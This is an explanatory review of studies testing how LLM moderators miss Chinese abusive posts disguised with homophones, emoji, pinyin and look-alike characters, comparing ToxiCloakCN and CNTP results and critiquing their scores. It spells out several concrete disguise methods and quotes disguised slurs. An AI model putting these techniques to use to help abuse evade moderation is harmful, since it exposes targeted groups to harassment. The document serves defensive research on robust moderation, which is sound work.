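# How Language-Model Moderators Miss Offensive Content Written in Homophones and Emoji

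## Homophones, emoji and how a moderator is scored

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing or hiding them. Large platforms leave much of this work to software. The newest tool is the large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which a platform can ask whether a post is offensive. An LLM used this way is an LLM moderator. People who post abuse often try to get past moderation software by changing how an offensive word is written while keeping its meaning clear to readers. Such a change is a disguise, which researchers also call perturbation, cloaking or obfuscation. Most of the research concerns Chinese, because Chinese writing offers so many ways to disguise a word.

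In a mild example from *Improving the Robustness of Speech Translation* (2018), Chinese internet users write 砖家 instead of 专家 (zhuānjiā, "expert") when they think an expert is talking nonsense. The new first character means "brick", but the two words sound the same, so a Chinese reader recognizes both the word and the mockery. A keyword filter for 专家 compares characters and finds no match. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives another mild example, in which a skull emoji replaces the first character of 杀人, "to kill someone". A reader sees the skull beside the character for "person" and understands a killing, but the filter finds only an emoji followed by a harmless character.

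### Why Mandarin has so many homophones

A Chinese character stands for one syllable. A Mandarin syllable has up to three parts: an opening consonant (the initial, which some syllables lack), the remaining sounds (the final) and a tone (the pitch of the voice over the syllable). Mandarin has four main tones, and changing the tone changes the word. *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (Ji, Hu and Hu, 2026) gives the examples bāi (break apart), bái (white), bǎi (put) and bài (bow), each with its own character. These spellings are pinyin, the official way of writing Mandarin sounds in Latin letters, with a mark over a vowel to show the tone. China adopted pinyin in 1958, and children there learn it when they start learning to read (Taft, 2026, *Native and non-native lexical processing in Mandarin*).

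Mandarin has far more characters than syllables. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, count about 418 syllables, or 1,298 once tones are included, against 3,500 characters in common use and roughly 13,000 altogether. That is an average of nearly three common characters per syllable counting tones, and more than eight ignoring them. Some syllables have many more, such as jiā, which is the sound of more than 20 characters, including those for "family", "plus" and "good". Many characters contain a component that hints at their pronunciation, but according to Taft only a small percentage sound identical to that component, so two homophones may look nothing alike.

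Readers often seem to overlook tone. Taft describes an experiment in which native speakers looked at two characters and decided whether they had the same pronunciation. They got 5.2% wrong when the characters differed only in the vowel and 27.8% wrong when they differed only in tone. The error rate for tone rose to 43.1% when people read the characters aloud. This probably helps explain why a replacement with the wrong tone stays readable, although judging pairs of single characters differs from reading a post.

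### Five kinds of replacement

An exact homophone, such as 砖家, keeps the initial, the final and the tone. A near-homophone sounds similar but changes at least one of them. Yang and colleagues give the idiom 歪瓜裂枣 (wāi guā liè zǎo), literally "crooked melons and cracked dates", an unkind phrase for odd-looking people. Its disguised form is 外挂列早 (wài guà liè zǎo), which makes no sense as written. They describe the two as sounding the same, but the first two characters differ in tone. Other near-homophones change a consonant or vowel. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, mention swaps between z and zh, and between n and l, which some dialects merge. "Paratrooper" (sǎnbīng) is used online in place of a vulgar word for "idiot" because it sounds much like it, as WYSU's *Don't get 'river-crabbed!' How China is cracking down on punny dissent* (2024) explains.

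It is not clear whether exact homophones or near-homophones are more common. Guo and colleagues call near-homophones "far more common" among disguises, while *Improving the Robustness of Speech Translation* reports that more than half of Chinese internet homophones keep the original word's pronunciation. Both statements rest on earlier work by others, and the second covers internet slang in general rather than abuse, so they may not conflict. The question matters because a test made only of exact homophones could be easier than what users write.

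Pinyin initials shorten a word to the first letter of each syllable, which can make it ambiguous. Yang and colleagues point out that "SR" can stand for shā rén (to kill someone) or shēng rì (birthday), and only the rest of the post shows which is meant. Writers also use full pinyin and digits. The digit 4, for example, is pronounced sì, which differs only in tone from sǐ, "to die".

An emoji can replace a word through its meaning or its sound. The skull in the opening example is used for its meaning, and a reader of any language could guess at it. An emoji chosen for its sound is harder to work out. *ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a test of LLM moderators on posts with homophones and emoji, shows a plant emoji standing for a common swear word. The plant represents the Chinese word for grass, cǎo, which sounds like the swear word. A reader has to name the picture in Mandarin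 and then notice what the name sounds like. Yang and colleagues' full list has eight kinds of disguise, some of which rely on the look or order of characters instead.

### Why people disguise words

Abuse is only one reason people write in homophones. In October 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the Ministry of Education announced a campaign against distorted sound, form and meaning in online writing. Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation* reproduces the notice in translation. Many Chinese users replied that the censors had caused the problem. China Digital Times archived and translated some of their comments, which the platform removed. One user wrote that people used homophones because there were too many "sensitive words". Another asked the platforms to publish their lists of blocked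 words. Taipei Times (2024) described puns and homophones as among the last safe ways for citizens to discuss sensitive subjects.

Censors can also suspect that an ordinary sentence has a hidden meaning. WYSU reports that censors took down a blogger's question about how to clean a flask. In Mandarin, the phrase sounds like the name of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

People also replace words by sound for fun or by mistake. Guo and colleagues collected posts from RedNote, a large Chinese social platform, that each contained some replacement by sound. Half of their final set is harmless, and most of that half came from wordplay or typing errors. Odd spelling is therefore weak evidence of abuse, and a moderator that treats it as strong evidence will flag jokes, typos and political speech along with insults.

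### Word lists, classifiers and language models

The oldest kind of moderator is a word list. It flags any post that contains a listed word and passes everything else. Because it ignores context, it flags a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. It also misses a listed word if one character changes, unless someone has added the new spelling.

A trained classifier learns from posts that people have labelled. Many classifiers build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns a post into a list of numbers that reflects the words and their context, and a small final layer learns which numbers go with offensive posts. COLDetector, one of the moderators that Xiao and colleagues tested, works this way. Its training data is COLD, a collection of 37,480 Chinese posts according to *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (Ren, Zhao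 and colleagues, 2026). A classifier like this can tell apart two uses of the same word, but it handles spellings poorly when they are rare or missing in its training data.

A platform can use an LLM as a moderator in two ways. It can prompt a general model, giving it the post with an instruction such as "answer 1 if this is offensive and 0 if it is not", or it can first fine-tune the model by continuing its training on labelled posts. Fine-tuning need not be expensive. Xiao and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it, in their case 4.1 million adjustable numbers, or 0.06% of the total. LLMs are attractive for moderating disguised posts because their training text includes slang, pinyin tables and puns, which might help them recover the hidden word much as a person does.

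### What a homophone does to the model's input

Before a language model processes a post, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token its number. *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Chinese token is usually a single character or a frequent string of characters. The characters 专 and 砖 therefore reach the model as different numbers, with no information that both are pronounced zhuān. Replacing 专 with 砖 can also break up a familiar word, since a tokenizer may have a single token for 专家 but need two for 砖家.

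Splitting a Chinese character into smaller pieces would not recover its sound. Computers usually store a character as three bytes, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes, and those bytes give the character's place in a code table. English letters, by contrast, carry much of a word's sound.

Si and colleagues built a tokenizer that keeps the sound. It spells each character in pinyin, including the tone, before splitting the text into tokens. Characters that differ in tone are still spelled differently, but exact homophones can come out as the same tokens, so the model loses a distinction it often needs. *Improving the Robustness of Speech Translation* warns that in machine translation, treating a character and its pinyin as equivalent adds a new source of ambiguity.

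A model with an ordinary tokenizer has to learn pronunciation from text about pronunciation. Yue, Shen and Lu (2026), in *Phun-Bench*, found that models do this well but use that knowledge poorly. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 made no mistakes when asked for the pinyin of common characters, while people scored 98%. The researchers then replaced every character in well-known four-character idioms with a homophone and asked for the original. People recovered nearly all of the idioms, while GPT-4o recovered 62% and DeepSeek-V3 66%. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, recovered 98%.

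Tone is the hardest part for models. Ji and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a character and two candidates, one of them a true homophone. The model chose correctly 98.4% of the time when the wrong candidate shared no part of the sound, but only 72.7% of the time when it differed in tone alone. Guessing would give 50%. Ji and colleagues call this distinction extremely easy for humans, but in an experiment that Taft describes, native speakers were right only about 72% of the time on pairs that differed only in tone. The tasks differ, so the similar scores may be a coincidence. It is also unclear how much poor tone knowledge would hurt a moderator, since people can overlook the tone and still read a near-homophone.

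### How to score a moderator

An invented example has 200 posts, 100 offensive and 100 harmless. On the undisguised originals, or base posts, a moderator flags 90 of the offensive posts and 5 of the harmless ones. Its detection rate, which many papers call recall, is 90%. The 5 harmless posts it flags are false positives, so its false positive rate is 5%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 90 out of 95, or 0.947.

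F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the offensive class, F1 is 0.923. F1 for the harmless class is calculated the same way, with "not flagged" as the correct answer. The moderator leaves 105 posts unflagged, and 95 of them are harmless, so precision is 0.905. Recall is 0.95, which gives an F1 of 0.927. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, 0.925.

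Now someone disguises the posts. The moderator still flags 5 harmless posts but catches only 50 of the offensive ones. The table adds two other moderators for comparison.

| Moderator | Offensive posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | F1, offensive | F1, harmless | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before disguise | 90 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.947 | 0.923 | 0.927 | 0.925 |
| After disguise | 50 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.909 | 0.645 | 0.776 | 0.710 |
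| Never flags anything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | none | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Flags odd spelling | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.692 | 0.783 | 0.706 | 0.744 |

Detection has fallen by 40 percentage points and macro F1 by about 0.21. Precision has barely changed because most of the remaining flags are still correct. A reader used to percentages could easily mistake the drop in macro F1 for a much milder failure than it is.

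A moderator that never flags anything still has a macro F1 of 0.33 on balanced data, because it gets every harmless post right. Xiao and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.003 for a word list on homophone posts. A list that matched nothing would score about 0.33, so a list scoring 0.003 would have to be wrong about nearly every post, including the harmless ones. The reported figure is probably a different score or a mistake.

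The last row of the table shows overcorrection, a rise in detection that comes from flagging unusual writing in general. This moderator catches as many disguised insults as the first one caught plain ones, but it also flags 40 of the 100 harmless posts. Its macro F1 is still higher than the score of the moderator that missed half the abuse. Neither the detection rate nor macro F1 would show the problem on its own, so the false positive rate is also needed.

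Papers on disguised posts report different scores. Xiao and colleagues give macro F1, Guo and colleagues give F1 for the offensive class alone, and Yang and colleagues give the detection rate along with an F1 score. In the invented example, the same moderator on the same disguised posts has a macro F1 of 0.71, an offensive-class F1 of 0.65 and a detection rate of 50%, so figures from different papers can't be compared directly.

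Balanced test sets also understate the problem of false positives. Suppose 1 post in 100 on a real platform is offensive. Out of 10,000 posts, a moderator with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495.

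## Rule-made homophones and emoji in Chinese posts: ToxiCloakCN

Xiao and colleagues built ToxiCloakCN in 2024 to test LLM moderators. It consists of Chinese posts that a program disguised by fixed rules. The models they tested are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers still use the posts and quote the results.

Xiao and colleagues released a preprint of the study in June 2024, then changed how they disguised the posts before presenting the work at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, that November. Scores on the base posts did not change, but many scores on the disguised posts are lower in the published version. Some of the published text still describes the preprint's results.

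### The source posts

The posts come from ToxiCN, a collection of 12,011 comments described by Lu, Xu and colleagues (2023) in *Facilitating Fine-grained Detection of Chinese Toxic Language*. They gathered the comments from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and Tieba, a network of discussion forums, by searching for keywords on gender, race, region and LGBTQ people. At least three trained annotators labelled each comment by majority vote, marking 54% as toxic. The annotators disagreed about a fair number of the comments even before anyone disguised them. Their Fleiss' kappa on whether a comment was toxic was 0.62, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

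The toxic label also covers comments that only report or condemn discrimination. Lu and colleagues put 610 of the 1,289 comments labelled as regional bias in this group. A moderator that lets such a comment through is counted as having missed abuse, though many people would call its decision correct.

Lu and colleagues also compiled a list of 1,032 insults, which Xiao and colleagues used to choose their base posts. They took 2,293 offensive posts containing a listed word and 2,289 harmless posts, preferring those that contained one too. This makes the test harder than a random sample would be, because an insult is only weak evidence that a post in the set is offensive. Of the offensive posts, 897 concern race, 683 gender, 506 LGBTQ people and 207 region.

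Some of the base posts were probably disguised already. In *Breaking the Cloak!*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a tool that restores disguised words, and found many homophones on the ToxiCN list. One is 辣鸡 (là jī, "spicy chicken"), which stands for 垃圾 (lā jī, "rubbish") and which they describe as more common on social media than the original word. The ToxiCloakCN study may therefore understate the gap between plain and disguised abuse, because it compares users' posts, some of them with familiar disguises, with versions that a program disguised further.

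### How the program disguised them

To make the homophone posts in the published version, the program used a public dictionary of homophones to replace every word on the insult list and then a random 30% of the characters in each post. It treated harmless posts the same way. Some replacements are near-homophones rather than exact ones. In one example, 河南人 (Hénán rén, "people from Henan province") becomes 贺楠仁 (hè nán rén), which changes the tone of the first syllable. Six of the 14 characters in that example sentence change (43%).

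For the emoji posts, the program replaced the listed insults and then 30% of the remaining words. It looked up each word in an emoji dictionary, and if it found no entry, it chose an emoji whose name sounded similar. Some pairings in the dictionary are hard to guess. For instance, 不 ("not") becomes a waving hand, and 那 (nà, "that") becomes a chili pepper, presumably because 辣 (là, "spicy") sounds a little like it.

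The preprint used a looser rule. Xiao and colleagues replaced words found in the homophone or emoji dictionary at a rate of 30%, whether or not those words were insulting. An insult could therefore stay in plain characters while harmless words around it changed. This is a serious weakness in a test of disguised offensive language, and the published version fixes it.

Xiao and colleagues write that they chose a 30% rate because higher rates made sentences unintelligible and lower rates did not look realistic, but neither version reports a test of whether people could read the disguised posts. Some of the models' errors may therefore be on posts that people could not understand either.

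The random replacements are also open to question, because someone hiding an insult has little reason to misspell everything around it. Xiao and colleagues defend the replacements by comparing their posts with five that they collected by hand from Tieba, which they judged to look more like the fully disguised versions than like versions in which only the insults had changed. But the writer of the first Tieba post, which has about 30 characters, disguised only a few words.

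### The models and their scores

Xiao and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o without further training and fine-tuned three smaller LLMs on COLD, all free to download: Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE and Mistral-7B. They also tested COLDetector, a BERT classifier trained on the same data. Each LLM judged the posts twice, once with the instruction in Chinese and once in English. Other prompts added pinyin to try to improve detection, with mixed results.

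The table gives macro F1 from both versions of the study.

| Model | Prompt | Base posts | Homophone, preprint | Homophone, published | Emoji, preprint | Emoji, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chinese | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.638 | 0.754 | 0.660 |
| GPT-4o | English | 0.764 | 0.709 | 0.677 | 0.621 | 0.610 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Chinese | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.599 | 0.649 | 0.615 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | English | 0.677 | 0.637 | 0.650 | 0.634 | 0.664 |
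| Qwen1.5-MoE | Chinese | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.650 | 0.640 | 0.631 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | English | 0.693 | 0.650 | 0.644 | 0.618 | 0.637 |
| Mistral-7B | Chinese | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.547 | 0.649 | 0.636 |
| Mistral-7B | English | 0.688 | 0.650 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.638 |
| COLDetector | none | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.566 | 0.615 | 0.622 |

Every model scored lower on disguised posts, although COLDetector's small drop on emoji posts was not statistically significant. With a Chinese prompt, GPT-4o scored almost 0.10 higher than the best fine-tuned model on the base posts, but slightly lower than Qwen1.5-MoE on the published homophone posts.

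Lower starting scores only partly explain why weaker models' scores fell less, although Xiao and colleagues give this as the reason. Starting scores do not explain the differences in the share of its advantage over guessing that each model lost. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on these balanced posts, so that advantage is the model's score minus 0.5. With Chinese prompts, homophones erased just over half of GPT-4o's advantage, three quarters of Mistral-7B's much smaller one, and only a quarter of Qwen1.5-MoE's.

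Comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of how much it matters whether the insult itself is disguised. When the program began to target insults, GPT-4o's loss with a Chinese prompt rose from 0.069 to 0.158 on homophones and from 0.042 to 0.136 on emoji. The fine-tuned models also did worse with Chinese prompts, but with English prompts all three did slightly better on the new emoji posts than on the old ones. Xiao and colleagues did not design this comparison as an experiment, so other differences between the two rounds may have contributed. For GPT-4o, at least, the preprint probably made disguise look less harmful than it is.

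The two versions also differ on which disguise hurts detection more. In the preprint, emoji lowered performance more than homophones in seven of the eight combinations of LLM and prompt language. In the published results, homophones lowered it more in five of the eight. The comparison was not quite fair in either version, because the program replaced a share of characters for one disguise and a share of words for the other. Since the ranking changed with the replacement rule, it is weak evidence about homophones and emoji in general.

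The published text also no longer fits the numbers on prompt language. Xiao and colleagues write that Chinese instructions consistently worked better for Chinese text. This is true of the base posts, and it was true of every LLM in the preprint. But in the published results, English instructions did better in six of the eight comparisons on disguised posts. For GPT-4o, English worked better on homophones and Chinese on emoji.

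Readers who quote the study should also avoid the percentages printed beside its emoji scores. The published table gives GPT-4o's loss with a Chinese prompt as 5.28%, but its score fell from 0.796 to 0.660, which is a 17% loss. The 5.28% figure matches the preprint's score of 0.754, so nobody seems to have recalculated the percentages when the scores changed.

The word list's score of 0.003, which looked impossible as a macro F1, appears only in the preprint. The list's score of 0.300 on the base posts is also impossible. Every offensive base post contains a listed word, so the list should flag all of them, which would give a macro F1 of at least about 0.33 even if it also flagged every harmless post. The published version still describes the word-list method but gives no score for it.

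Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, extend the results to newer models. Their scores for the older models match the published ones to the third decimal place. They probably copied these scores, so the match is not an independent check. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on COLD. On the homophone posts, the smaller model's score fell from 0.688 to 0.603 and the larger model's from 0.693 to 0.624. Both scores fell more than Qwen1.5-MoE's had, so the newer generation was no more resistant.

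### Missed abuse or false flags

The fall in macro F1 could come from missed abuse or from extra false positives, and Xiao and colleagues give neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate. GPT-4o's 0.64 on homophone posts would be consistent with catching 38% of the abuse and wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless posts, or with catching 95% and wrongly flagging 62%.

A moderator can't do well by flagging every oddly spelled post, because the program disguised harmless posts in the same way as offensive ones. A model that did this would score about 0.33. In the study, the models became worse at telling offensive posts from harmless ones. A plausible reason is that they missed abuse, but the scores alone can't establish this.

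### Race, gender, LGBTQ people and region

Xiao and colleagues also broke down the models' errors by target, using the Chinese prompt. For every target, all the models made more errors on the disguised posts than on the base posts. The researchers point out that the increase for the three fine-tuned models was smaller on regional bias than on the other targets, while GPT-4o showed a clear increase there too. The paragraph reporting this is the same in both versions of the paper, although the disguised posts changed in between, so it is uncertain which posts it describes.

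*ToxiCloakCN* suggests that COLD may contain little about regional bias, which would make the fine-tuned models poor at detecting it, disguised or not. But Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) count 11,515 comments in COLD that contain keywords about region only, compared with 7,103 about gender only. LGBTQ people are the target missing from COLD's list of topics.

A difference in labelling could be a better explanation. Deng and colleagues count comments that oppose prejudice as harmless, and their test set has 369 such comments about region, more than about race and gender combined. But ToxiCN labels reports of regional discrimination as toxic. A model trained on COLD might therefore miss posts labelled offensive in ToxiCN even when they are undisguised, so disguising them would cause fewer new errors. Nobody seems to have tested this. With only 207 offensive posts about region, chance could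 also account for part of the pattern.

### GPT-4o's explanations beside human ones

Xiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its verdicts on disguised offensive posts to see whether it understood what it was judging. They compared its answers with those of two students who use Chinese social media. They present six cases, three with homophones and three with emoji. GPT-4o reached the right verdict in four, but its explanation agreed with the human one in only two.

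In the first homophone case, GPT-4o listed four phrases that made the post offensive. Three appeared in the post in ordinary characters. The fourth was a vulgar verb that the program had replaced with a homophone, and GPT-4o gave it in its original spelling. GPT-4o could evidently recover at least some homophones, although the three undisguised phrases might have been enough for it to judge the post offensive.

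In the second case, GPT-4o reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The writer boasts of having reported and "roasted" a woman, and refers to her with a disguised slur. GPT-4o took two of the characters, 家爆 (jiā bào), as the Chinese short form of "domestic violence", which is pronounced the same way, and objected that this was not a serious way to refer to it. It also called the slur insulting but couldn't explain what it meant.

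GPT-4o got the third case wrong, and the cause seems to be that it did not know a slang insult. The post uses the name of a chocolate egg with a toy inside as an insult for overweight women. The only homophone is in the last word, where 号 (hào) replaces 好 (hǎo, "good"). GPT-4o quoted the sentence with 好 restored but described it as a humorous remark about a toy, so it would probably have missed the undisguised post as well.

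The emoji cases also vary in difficulty. GPT-4o got the first one right, helped by a vulgar word and the word for AIDS, which the program had left in characters. The second post argues that women will be unhappy if they get close to ordinary men, whom it mocks as overconfident. An emoji replaces the "not" in the Chinese word for "unhappy". GPT-4o missed the negation and read the post as a claim that women need men to be happy. It called this sexist, so its verdict was right, but it identified the target of the insult as women instead of men. A platform that sorts complaints by target would misfile the post, even though the result would count as a success if only verdicts were checked.

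The last post is almost entirely emoji, followed by the English word "house". The post wishes a bad death on men who fawn over women, and "house" stands for 好死 (hǎo sǐ, "a good death"). The students understood it, but GPT-4o found no clear meaning and judged it harmless. Neither of the program's rules produces English words, so a user probably wrote "house" in the original post.

Six cases are too few to say how often any of this happens. GPT-4o also did not explain the undisguised versions, so it is unclear which misreadings came from the disguise and which from unfamiliar slang.

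### Why the scores fell

Xiao and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to how LLMs work. These models learn to predict the next word from the words before it, and a homophone or emoji is improbable in that sequence. The researchers argue that this disrupts the chain of probabilities and therefore the model's judgment. They did not measure any probabilities, so the explanation is a hypothesis.

The tool that Ma and colleagues built provides some indirect evidence that disguised insults tend to be less probable than the originals. It looks for text that sounds like a word on a cleaned list of insults. It then uses a language model to calculate the probability of the whole post as written and with the insult restored, and restores the insult if that makes the post more probable. Using Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese LLM, the tool located 69% of the disguised characters in ToxiCloakCN, and 91% of the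 characters it changed were disguised. However, this test was easier than the full one. The counts Ma and colleagues report imply that only about 2.6% of the characters in their copy needed restoring, so they apparently used posts without the random replacements.

A low probability doesn't have to lead to a wrong verdict, since this tool uses it to detect the disguise. COLDetector's results are also hard to explain with the hypothesis. It is built on BERT, which doesn't predict each word from the words before it, yet homophones still removed almost half of its advantage over guessing. A direct test would measure how much each disguise lowers a post's probability and check whether the posts with the largest drops are the ones the model misjudges.

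## Eight kinds of disguise compared on the same posts

In 2025, Yang and colleagues compared homophones and emoji more evenly than ToxiCloakCN had. Their dataset, CNTP, contains toxic Chinese posts disguised in eight ways. Each disguise alters the toxic part of the post and about the same share of its characters. The researchers asked nine LLMs whether each version was toxic, and homophones reduced detection the most. With a Chinese prompt, the models flagged an average of 86% of the original posts, 74% of the emoji posts and 51% of the homophone posts.

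### The eight disguises

Three of the disguises change how a word looks. Look-alike substitution replaces a character with one of similar shape, such as 也 ("also") for 池 ("pond"). Splitting writes a character's parts side by side, so 树 ("tree") becomes 木又寸. Traditional script uses the older, more complex forms that people still write in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, such as 樂 instead of 乐 ("happy").

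Homophones, pinyin initials and full pinyin rely on sound. CNTP's homophones include near-homophones. Full pinyin spells out the whole word in Latin letters without tone marks, so "da ren" could mean either 打人 ("to hit someone") or 大人 ("grown-up"). The remaining two kinds are emoji replacement and shuffled order, which rearranges the characters of a word. Shuffling sometimes produces another real word, as when 计算 ("calculate") becomes 算计 ("scheme").

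### How Yang and colleagues made the posts

Yang and colleagues sampled 2,533 toxic and 2,696 harmless comments from ToxiCN, the collection ToxiCloakCN is based on. GPT-4o-mini, guided by a few examples, picked out the toxic part of each toxic comment. Four native speakers checked its choices and judged 98.6% correct, meaning that the chosen text covered everything toxic and nothing harmless. ToxiCloakCN's program instead used a fixed list of insults, so it could not target any others.

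Each toxic post was then disguised in eight ways. The disguises changed 28% of a post's characters on average, ranging from 27% to 29% depending on the disguise. Only the toxic part changes, so with a share this large, many of the posts are probably short. In the example about "crooked melons and cracked dates", four of the eight characters change.

The annotators also rated how easy the disguised posts were to understand, from 1 (completely unreadable) to 5 (fully readable). Two annotators had degrees in literature and two in engineering. Yang and colleagues discarded posts that scored below 3. This seems to have removed very few, since 20,087 of a possible 20,264 versions remain. Ratings are weaker evidence of readability than a test in which people write down the hidden word, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between the annotators.

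The table shows the readability ratings beside the average detection rates of the nine models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Disguise | Readability (1 to 5) | Detection rate, Chinese prompt | Detection rate, English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base posts) | not rated | 86.2% | 80.8% |
| Traditional script | 4.5 | 89.7% | 80.8% |
| Full pinyin | 4.4 | 79.4% | 66.1% |
| Shuffled order | 3.8 | 77.5% | 64.3% |
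| Emoji | 3.9 | 73.6% | 62.3% |
| Split characters | 3.5 | 69.4% | 54.5% |
| Look-alike characters | 3.7 | 69.3% | 55.9% |
| Pinyin initials | 3.5 | 56.5% | 44.7% |
| Homophones | 4.2 | 51.3% | 37.8% |

For most of the disguises, the models did worse where people found the posts harder to read. The exception was homophones, which annotators found easier to read than emoji but the models flagged far less often. Of the eight disguises, homophones had the widest gap between human readers and LLM moderators, which makes them the most worrying for a platform.

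Full pinyin, like a homophone, gives the reader only the sound of the hidden word. With a Chinese prompt, the models flagged 79% of the full-pinyin posts, 28 percentage points more than the homophone posts, so they could evidently often work out an insult from its sound. Pinyin may be easier to sound out because Latin letters in a Chinese sentence have no other meaning, while a homophone is a real character with a meaning of its own. But the models may also have treated the letters themselves as a sign of offensive content, without understanding the post any better.

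### Results for the nine models

The next table gives each model's detection rate with a Chinese prompt, then with an English prompt. All nine models are now old. R1-Llama-8B is a small Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. GLM-4-Air, Yi-1.5-9B and the two Qwen models also come from Chinese companies.

| Model | Base posts | Homophones | Pinyin initials | Emoji |
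|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 92% / 90% | 49% / 43% | 57% / 50% | 71% / 68% |
| GPT-4o | 81% / 77% | 49% / 21% | 56% / 26% | 73% / 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% / 86% | 44% / 32% | 51% / 35% | 73% / 62% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 72% / 63% | 46% / 27% | 48% / 26% | 58% / 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% / 71% | 39% / 26% | 42% / 28% | 59% / 47% |
| GLM-4-Air | 89% / 92% | 53% / 52% | 55% / 58% | 77% / 77% |
| Qwen-turbo | 91% / 90% | 68% / 49% | 79% / 62% | 90% / 73% |
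| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% / 74% | 53% / 37% | 53% / 50% | 71% / 62% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91% / 84% | 61% / 54% | 69% / 68% | 89% / 87% |

Every model flagged fewer homophone posts than emoji posts in every prompt language. Of the eight disguises, homophones had the lowest detection rate in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt language. In the other two, pinyin initials were lowest by less than one point.

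The size of the loss varies much more. GPT-4o with an English prompt flagged only 21% of the homophone posts, while Qwen-turbo with a Chinese prompt flagged 68%. Yang and colleagues write that detection of homophones and pinyin initials was "consistently below 60%", but six of the 36 figures in their table are higher, all for Qwen-turbo or Yi-1.5-9B. Emoji barely affected these two models under some conditions, and Yi-1.5-9B with an English prompt flagged slightly more emoji posts than base posts.

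Chinese models did not reliably do better. With Chinese prompts, Qwen-turbo did best on homophones and DeepSeek-V3, also Chinese, did worst. Step-by-step reasoning did not protect o3-mini either. With a Chinese prompt, it had the highest detection rate on the base posts but lost 43 points on homophones. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, restored nearly all the idioms in the test by Yue and colleagues, but they had told it that there was something to restore, which a moderator would have to detect without being told.

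Yang and colleagues chose a few examples to illustrate GPT-4o's mistakes, so the examples don't show how common each mistake is. One post calls a man a traitor, 汉奸 (hànjiān). The disguised version replaces the word with 韩箭 (hánjiàn), literally "Korean arrow", which changes both tones, and GPT-4o found nothing toxic in it. In another post, look-alike characters hide a label for mediocre but overconfident men, and GPT-4o took the sentence as praise for someone's persuasive speech. Where two emoji stood for a vulgar word for "idiot", GPT-4o read them as patience and joy.

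### Traditional script and the missing false positive rate

Traditional script raised detection above the base rate in 12 of the 18 combinations. With a Chinese prompt, detection rose from 81% to 94% for GPT-4o and from 86% to 94% for GPT-4o-mini. The improvement is hard to explain, because changing the script doesn't change what a post means. LLMs learn from a great deal of text in traditional script, but that might only explain why the change would do no harm.

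Yang and colleagues suggest that the change makes models more sensitive to harmful content. The models could also be overcorrecting, meaning that a mixture of old and new characters makes them more willing to flag any post. CNTP can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because it disguises only toxic posts. False positives were rare on its harmless posts, which are in ordinary writing (2.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.7% for GPT-4o-mini), but these rates don't show how often the models would flag a harmless post in traditional script, pinyin or emoji.

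The paper also reports an F1 score for each model, which should reflect false positives, but these scores don't match its other results. With a detection rate of 86% and a false positive rate of 2.7%, GPT-4o-mini should have an F1 of about 0.91 on the base posts. Its average detection rate on disguised posts would give about 0.79, but the paper reports 0.60. The detection rates are therefore safer to quote than the F1 scores.

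### Prompt language and wording

All nine models had a higher average detection rate on disguised posts with the Chinese prompt than with the English one. The mean across the models was 71% with the Chinese prompt and 58% with the English prompt. On base posts the difference was only about 5 points, so an English prompt seems to lower detection more when a post is disguised. GPT-4o was affected most, and its detection rate fell 4 points on base posts and 28 points on homophones when the prompt was switched to English. GLM-4-Air's detection rate hardly changed.

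Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompt and the post being in the same language. That is plausible, but a Chinese prompt may instead make a model more likely to flag any post. ToxiCloakCN gives some reason to suspect this. Its published results do take false positives into account, and in them English prompts usually did better on disguised posts. GPT-4o scored higher on homophones in ToxiCloakCN with English prompts than with Chinese ones, whereas in CNTP its detection rate with English prompts was less than half its rate with Chinese ones. This pattern could arise if Chinese prompts make a model flag more harmless posts as well as more toxic ones, although the two studies also worded their prompts differently.

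The wording of a prompt can matter as much as its language. Yang and colleagues tried a shorter and a longer version of each prompt on GPT-4o-mini, Qwen-turbo and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen-turbo had the best homophone result in the main experiment, detecting 68%, but it detected only 26% with the short Chinese prompt and 37% with the long one. Its detection of posts in traditional script also fell, from 95% to 54% with the short prompt, so the model was probably more reluctant to flag toxic posts in general.

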